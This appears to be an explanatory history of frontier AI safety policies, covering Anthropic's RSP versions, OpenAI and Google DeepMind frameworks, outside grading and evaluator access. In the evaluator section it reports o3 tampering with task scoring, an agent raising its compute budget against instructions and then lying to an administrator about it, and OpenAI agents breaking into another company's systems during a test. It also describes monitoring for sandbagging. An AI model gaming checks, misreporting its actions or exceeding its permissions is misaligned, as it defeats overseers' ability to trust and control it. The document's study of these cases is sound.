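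Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that removed this promise, described the previous policy as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

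Anthropic's exception was narrower than ARC Evals' escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only if AI would help defend against it. It would consult governments and present its case to the public as far as possible. ARC Evals' clause covered risks from ordinary competitors and required no public explanation, but unlike Anthropic's exception, it required the developer to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe.

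Accountability was mostly internal. The board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both bodies every quarter. Anthropic would publish test results "where possible". These rules made it harder to change the policy secretly, but not much harder to change it openly. ARC Evals had asked for ways for outsiders to verify compliance, but the policy provided few.

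The differences mattered because people argued about the two documents as if they were the same. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained in a comment quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that people kept conflating the one real policy, Anthropic's, with an ideal one in the minds of some ARC Evals staff.

### Version 2.0, October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortfalls, listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests had not been designed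 around the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, and the late tests do sound harmless. The omitted techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but outsiders could not check that it was complete. Anthropic concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexibility.

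Version 2.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on October 15, 2024. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced".

Anthropic replaced the vague limit on misuse with a clearer one, which a model would cross if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also put the burden of proof on itself. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, which could trigger stronger safeguards.

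It also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Several commitments became looser:

- The interval for testing improvements made after training went from three months to six. Anthropic said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It kept the fourfold trigger for effective compute, but replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts.
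- Autonomous replication stopped being a threshold. Anthropic would look instead for the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that passed the old replication tests had to have ASL-3 safeguards, but at the new checkpoint Anthropic only aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 security standard.
- Expert testers still had to find serious misuse highly unlikely, but Anthropic no longer specified how long they should try or exactly what would count as passing.
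- The ASL-3 security standard no longer covered state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. Version 1.0 had promised to make theft expensive for states.

Version 2.0 kept the promise to pause but gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause. If a model required ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

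The revised policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic put on a list of abilities to investigate. Anthropic also had not yet set thresholds for ASL-4, but it promised to test against them before deploying an ASL-3 model. Version 1.0 had required it to define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model.

Outside evaluators had a slightly larger but still optional role. Anthropic would consider their findings "when available" and ask outside experts to comment on its reports, mainly to improve its methods later. It expected independent specialists to test its ASL-3 security. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic credited METR with introducing the RSP framework and thanked unnamed "external groups" for guidance on the policy itself. The replication tests, the part ARC Evals had most clearly shaped,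 had served as a trigger for stronger safeguards for about a year.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2, spring 2025

Version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, filled some of the gaps above ASL-3. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into two levels with their own safeguards, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, later wrote that the policy still gave little detail about the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5.

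Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, changed a footnote about theft by insiders. Version 2.0 had required Anthropic to protect its model weights from its own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it meant that the standard no longer covered some of the people best placed to steal a model, in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it.

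Anthropic mentions no outside evaluator in its summaries of either version.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because, according to Karnofsky, it could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of a model helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The burden of proof introduced in version 2.0 therefore seems to have made a difference, since a policy that required proof of danger might not have triggered the safeguards.

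Karnofsky gives the fullest account of what the policy changed inside the company. As an early promoter of RSPs and an employee defending the policy's replacement, he had reasons both to credit RSPs with some success and to criticize the old version.

Karnofsky's best example of success is the work on jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, and Karnofsky wrote that researchers prioritized them largely because of the RSP. The filters also needed help from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that companies offering Claude on their own platforms used the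 same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

Karnofsky believed that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. He was unsure whether this resistance, which covered only a narrow set of dangerous uses, had been worth the effort.

Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 safeguards, published in October 2024, seven months before the activation, support part of this account. They included filters on requests and answers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. Anthropic was therefore connecting this work to the policy well before anyone needed to defend the policy's record. The plans can't show that Anthropic would have done less without an RSP, since a company selling a powerful model has other reasons to stop people using it to make weapons.

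The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky wrote that the ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so such limits can make theft slow and easier to notice. Anthropic had not included these limits in the controls it listed in October 2024. Karnofsky considered the limits a fairly good bet, but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company more generally.

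Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing theft of the weights even by technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to them. Karnofsky considered this unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believed Anthropic probably met this easier standard even without the limits on outbound data. Version 2.2 adopted the easier interpretation. Whether this weakened or clarified the commitment depends on what the earlier text meant, but an outside reader would reasonably have expected the stricter standard from the wording of version 2.0.

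There is little evidence from outside Anthropic. Under *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post from May 2024, a commenter who appears to have worked at Anthropic said that the company did implement its policy for reporting violations. Another commenter replied that a company could publish everything Anthropic had published and still have a weak or fake system. Outsiders could see the filters and try to defeat them, but they could not see why Anthropic had built them or whether its security met the standard.

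The policy's effect on what Anthropic published is easier to check. Karnofsky wrote that the company produced a report on its ASL-3 safeguards explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. When staff later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The policy also had a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own aims. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February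 2026, it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

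## Adoption by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

In 2023, ARC Evals expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong safety policy within months. It was right about the timing. OpenAI (2023) introduced a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy took effect. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, nearly eight months after ARC Evals' template.

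ARC Evals got its second adopter, OpenAI, on schedule, but it is harder to say whether these policies were reasonably strong. The first version of OpenAI's policy had a clear, strict rule about releases. As Fortune (2025) described it, OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". But the policy had little on the danger of a model acting against its developers' intentions. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the policy had given alignment "one extremely frustrating sentence".

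### The Seoul commitments

Governments then widened adoption through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, Google DeepMind a few days before. The other nine came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

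According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the remaining eight signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a policy for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices.

Two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had still not published a full policy by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies. The institute advised both to publish one, two years after they had agreed to do so. It gave the same advice to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had never signed.

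### Nine elements in twelve policies

For *Common Elements*, METR looked for nine elements in each policy and quoted the passages in which it found them.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
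| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

These counts show which topics companies wrote about, and a company could write about a topic without binding itself to do much. METR counted all twelve companies under accountability because it included intentions to set up oversight. It also counted any update process, whether the process restrained the company, as Anthropic's rules on board approval and advance publication did, or only announced that the policy would change.

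Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both deployment and development. All three policies without capability thresholds came after the Seoul commitments. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, most of which are harms that don't begin at a new level of model ability. The Seoul commitments thus increased the number of policies partly by adding ones without capability thresholds, the template's central mechanism.

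The companies that did set thresholds often chose similar ones. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold covers helping people with something like an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's covers helping a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, and G42's covers helping someone with only introductory experience in biology. All three resemble ARC Evals' sample limit, though ARC Evals also specified how skilled such a person would have to become with the model's help. Most policies also cover cyberattacks, and many cover the automation of AI research.

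Far fewer companies named autonomous replication, the danger that ARC Evals had studied first, as a threat. Of the twelve companies, Magic is the only one for which METR lists it by name as a covered threat. OpenAI had tracked replication within a broader category called model autonomy. In April 2025, it moved replication to a list of risks for further research because it thought the threat model was too immature. Anthropic had dropped replication as a threshold six months earlier.

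### OpenAI and Google DeepMind against the template

In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to new models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version, numbered 3.1. The table compares the two frameworks on the template's five components.

| Component | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
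|---|---|---|
| Limits | "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Protections | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical. Standards for Critical not yet written | A recommended security level for each threshold. Other safeguards may be chosen when a model reaches it |
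| Evaluation | Automated tests before every covered release, and deeper tests if an internal advisory group wants them | Early-warning tests before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again if a later version is materially more capable |
| Response | No release at High without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, a halt to development until standards exist | No outside release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Further development requires security that the company judges adequate |
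| Accountability | Executives decide and a board committee oversees them. Outside testing is conditional | Unnamed internal bodies decide. Review at least once a year |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the template's approach to testing more fully than its other parts. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, gives them the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what they can do. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" designed to be reached before the actual thresholds, and its tests include whatever equipment a likely attacker would have. These practices guard against the under-testing that ARC Evals had admitted in its own early work.

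OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to a looser testing schedule than Anthropic did in 2023. Neither promises a test after a fixed number of months or a fixed increase in computing power. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research also gives little warning, because a model reaches it only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. OpenAI defines its Critical level for self-improvement partly by a similar after-the-fact measure: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The definition also includes an earlier sign, an AI research scientist better than any human.

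OpenAI's policy is clearer than Google DeepMind's about when development must stop. For each of the policy's three risks, staff must halt further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security. Google DeepMind's policy states when the company will deem a model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment, but only implies that work would otherwise stop. For misuse, Google DeepMind's deployment safeguards are a condition only for external release, so only inadequate security could block further training.

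Outside checks are weak in both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. OpenAI will bring in third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if good testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, but top executives can reject the recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Google DeepMind's section on governance is one paragraph long and names no committee or officer. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new security standard and the lower warning levels but called the governance section thin. Google DeepMind aims, but does not commit, to inform governments if a model past a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and the company decides when that condition is met.

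AI Lab Watch thought the second version of OpenAI's policy was clearly better than the first because it addressed misaligned models inside the company and fitted tests and safeguards together more sensibly. But it still considered the policy "totally inadequate", especially on the risks from misaligned models, and objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Without that standard, OpenAI could hardly fail its own requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

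### Allowances for competitors

OpenAI measures the help a model adds against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI, so neither company's thresholds move when a competitor releases something dangerous. Both companies take competitors into account at the next step, when they decide how much protection is enough.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Fortune summarized this as OpenAI saying it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

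ARC Evals' escape clause would have made a developer admit to the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI's clause requires no such admission, because it applies only if following the competitor adds little danger. OpenAI must still tell the public, which ARC Evals had not required. OpenAI wrote that it would keep its protections stronger than the competitor's to avoid a "race to the bottom", a worry Anthropic had also cited in 2023.

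Google DeepMind makes comparison with other developers a routine part of its decisions. When it assesses a release, it may take into account that an equally capable public model has weaker protections. It can also deem its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Neither provision requires it to announce when a comparison has changed its decision. The company argues that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. That is a reasonable argument, because guarding one set of weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous model. But if every company accepted its competitors' security as good enough, the most careless could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective at least slows that process.

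By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors. In December 2025, METR had quoted Meta's policy as still promising to stop development if the company could not mitigate a critical risk. OpenAI adopted the clause weakening its pledge in 2025, the year before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so OpenAI at least was not imitating that decision.

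### Astra and OpenAI's halt clause

OpenAI's promise to halt was first seriously tested in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

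By August 18, OpenAI had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

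OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first.

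The two-week pause is good evidence that a threshold can delay a developer other than Anthropic, though the threshold was not the only reason for it. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents had recently broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident. A company with no safety policy might well have stopped training for a while after such an embarrassment.

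It is also unclear how fully OpenAI followed its own rule. The policy required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the standard. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached this level, but it had not done so by August 18. Without a published standard, outsiders had nothing to compare the results with. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large improvement, but the policy did not set a required refusal rate or specify how much protection the other layers had to add.

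In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. On September 28, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, and that it was working on a framework to require it.

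### How much was METR's doing

METR says it introduced the concept behind these policies in 2023. Anthropic's acknowledgments support this claim in its own case. The evidence about the other companies is weaker, and much of it points to other causes for their policies.

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, only about a month after ARC Evals published its template, OpenAI described its coming Preparedness Framework and said it was setting up a dedicated team to run it. OpenAI had probably either begun the work on its own or heard ARC Evals' ideas before publication. The second is quite possible, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and had been consulting several parties about its proposal.

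OpenAI's 2025 version gives more detail about where its ideas came from. In two separate footnotes, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy partly inspired its criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI also mentions feedback from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government, and credits publications by "external researchers". None of these passages names METR, though it could be among those researchers.

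Google DeepMind's 2026 policy cites METR in a footnote on the wider discussion that informed the policy. The footnote also links to a UK government paper on safety processes, two Anthropic pages, an OpenAI page and the Frontier Model Forum's reports. The link to METR goes to METR's running list of published policies, not to the 2023 template. When Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the previous version of the policy, they credited continuing collaborations with experts across the industry.

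The dates suggest that governments mattered a great deal. OpenAI announced its policy for one summit, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its policy days before the next, in Seoul. Google DeepMind's second version appeared on February 4, 2025, shortly before a third summit, in Paris. Three days later, OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it had kept its promises from the first two summits, beginning with the Preparedness Framework. Nine of the twelve companies published no such policy until they had been asked to sign commitments in Seoul, and a nonprofit with a good template could not have put that kind of pressure on Amazon or Samsung.

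METR and its predecessor probably deserve much of the credit for the form of these policies, in which a developer tests for a dangerous ability and must add a safeguard if it finds one. Most of that influence seems to have reached other companies through Anthropic's example and then through governments that took up the idea. Competition with Anthropic would also explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before most of the industry, though neither company has said so. METR had much less influence on the substance. The companies kept the thresholds and the tests, which a developer can run for itself, but gave less weight to outside verification and an unconditional halt, which are more burdensome.

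As far as is documented, other evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, have worked with these companies mostly on testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists Apollo Research among the groups that the company has given access to assess its models and safeguards. Such work can change how a company applies its policy. For example, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, it said that government agencies and selected AI safety organizations would test the model.

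METR still helps companies draft policies. It offers to talk to any frontier developer that is considering one and has written example texts. METR (2025) based one of them, a model policy from August 2025, mainly on the European Union's code of practice and only secondarily on *Common Elements*. By then the evaluators were adapting rules that governments had written. METR said the example was not necessarily its view of an ideal policy.

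### Grades from outside groups

METR lists developers' policies without grading them, and states that listing a policy is not an endorsement. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade the policies, which they can do without developers' permission, and both have been much more critical than METR.

The policies score low on SaferAI's standards, which come from other dangerous industries. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median of about 18 percent. The main complaint is that the policies are vague, so a reader often cannot predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

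The 54 percent figure is the most useful of these numbers because it shows that the typical company could triple its score by copying practices its competitors already use. The immaturity of AI risk science doesn't explain why it hasn't done so, though it might be the only reason for a low score against nuclear power or aviation.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, assesses companies on much more than their safety policies. Its July 2026 index used 37 indicators in six areas, on topics ranging from watermarks to military contracts. Four of the indicators concern safety policies and follow the usual steps of risk management: identifying, analyzing and treating risks, and governing the process. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies on public evidence and on survey answers from the five that responded.

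| Company | Safety policy grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The order is plausible, but the grades deserve some caution. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored slightly above an F without publishing a policy, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. The experts also depended on what companies chose to disclose. They could say that a promise was vague or had disappeared, but they could not inspect a company's security or repeat its tests. They called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost".

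It is hard to find a policy change that the graders caused. According to the index, five companies published or updated fuller policies as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the law had more influence. The index also included a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before using it widely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, but the Hugging Face incident is a likelier reason for them than the index's C grade. The survey may have had a more direct effect, since companies responded to it by answering questions about whistleblowing and outside testing that their published policies had left open.

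### Legal requirements

Laws now require the largest developers to have such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own policy in April 2025, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says that its own policy remains the foundation and includes practices that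 go beyond the law. Both the Californian law and the European code let companies decide how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. Because California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they write, a developer with a vaguer framework has less to comply with.

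## What evaluators could see and publish, 2023 to early 2026

Safety policies largely let developers decide on outside testing, so evaluation organizations had to negotiate access for each piece of work. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators at the end of 2025 almost always worked under confidential, one-off contracts and rarely had more than a few weeks with a model. OpenAI and METR have each published some of the terms they worked under, so their dealings are easier to follow than most.

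### The 2023 pilots

In early 2023, OpenAI let ARC Evals test several early versions of GPT-4. ARC Evals could not fine-tune them and did not have the version OpenAI released, which handled longer inputs and solved some problems better. These differences mattered because short input limits and weaker problem-solving had limited the earlier versions in tests of dangerous autonomy.

OpenAI admitted in GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments. METR later quoted the system card's passage in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

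ARC Evals tested Anthropic's Claude in the same period. Both companies gave it computing credits to support its research. Its nondisclosure agreements would have prevented it from warning outsiders of anything alarming. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect a decision to release a model.

In 2023, ARC Evals described these arrangements as "public partnerships" to evaluate the two companies' systems, though it called its first public report a pilot study. METR said in a 2024 statement that the partnerships were not oversight, as readers could easily have assumed, and that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Both sides probably learned from the pilots how such testing might work, but the pilots gave the public very little protection.

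### Testing models before release

METR published its next report on a developer's model, GPT-4o, in August 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. METR needed nobody's approval to publish those results, but it had no private information about the models or how the companies used them.

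METR takes no payment for this work, but other evaluators may. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, through direct payment or credits for using its models, and that some decline. It also said that payment never depends on the results.

Brief access to models made some results hard to interpret. When METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not set a confident upper limit on their abilities. Many of the models' failures looked fixable, and small changes to the software around them improved their performance substantially. With more time, METR might have found the models considerably more capable.

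According to OpenAI's system card (2025), METR had 15 days with early versions of o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret its own results. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of all attempts. In one task, where the model had to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but the model's outputs would not necessarily have shown this. To check properly, evaluators would probably have to examine the model's internal reasoning.

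Apollo Research tested the same two models for scheming and strategic deception. OpenAI said its outside assessors received both early versions and the final release candidates, but it did not say how long Apollo had for testing or whether Apollo accepted payment. Apollo found that the models schemed less than o1 in its tests but still sometimes deceived people. In one test, an agent had a budget of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. The agent raised the budget to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

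Apollo thought these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming but could do smaller harm without proper monitoring. OpenAI published these findings in its system card, so it was willing to release some embarrassing results. It had also let Apollo publish a separate report on o1, after reviewing the report for confidentiality and accuracy.

### More access, on OpenAI's word

In August 2025, METR could examine GPT-5's reasoning. It used another AI system to search that reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described as one of two advances in method. The search helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also detected many cases of cheating.

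The other advance was an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about things METR could not observe itself. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that greater access and better evaluation science had made the GPT-5 tests more meaningful than earlier ones.

METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and published an unusually detailed schedule of the evaluation. The schedule shows how little time an outside group could have with the right version of a model.

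| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | OpenAI gave METR access to an early version |
| 5 | METR gained access to that version's reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist |
| 7 | OpenAI provided another version, also with visible reasoning |
| 10 | OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist |
| 11 | METR learned that the version from November 7 was final |
| 12 | METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
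| 14 | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review |
| 19 | METR published its report |

METR collected its main results after it learned of the bug, so it had two days before it sent the preliminary report and a week before publication. Brundage and colleagues list such disruptions among the ordinary obstacles evaluators face, along with tight limits on how fast they can query a model.

METR also relied heavily on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any tools it knew would drastically improve performance, and that it had no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not independently verified them.

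The checklist made METR's dependence on OpenAI's answers visible, which was better than leaving such assumptions unstated. A false answer could still have misled METR, though OpenAI would then have been on record as giving it. METR also considered the danger that a model would sabotage work inside OpenAI, but left it out of the GPT-5 assessment, partly because a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the company.

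### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before METR could publish it. METR said it had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

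OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is broader than the review METR describes. Checking facts is useful, but a company and an evaluator can easily disagree about whether a conclusion is accurate, and only the company had a contractual right to withhold approval.

OpenAI disclosed excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. One lets evaluators use their work for noncommercial research, provided they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator that signed it would have needed permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the evaluator's report.

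The redactions METR has described were fairly minor. After a reader asked about the GPT-5 report, METR's Lucas Sato listed three kinds of removed material: details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't confirm that, but they can use the list to judge how much the missing material might matter.

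METR also restricts what its staff may say. Under confidentiality rules it described in February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels and uses animal codenames for unreleased models. Staff may not comment on a developer on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping judgments, such as that no company is close to some ability. These rules make it easier for developers to trust METR with their secrets, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people outside the companies from saying much in public beyond what METR officially publishes.

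### The gpt-oss review

In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to examine its methods for testing gpt-oss-120b rather than test the model itself. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model's weights. A malicious person could then fine-tune it for dangerous work, and OpenAI could not take it back. OpenAI therefore did such fine-tuning itself to see whether the model could reach the High threshold in its policy for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks. It thought outsiders generally lacked the infrastructure to repeat these experiments, so it invited several groups to criticize them.

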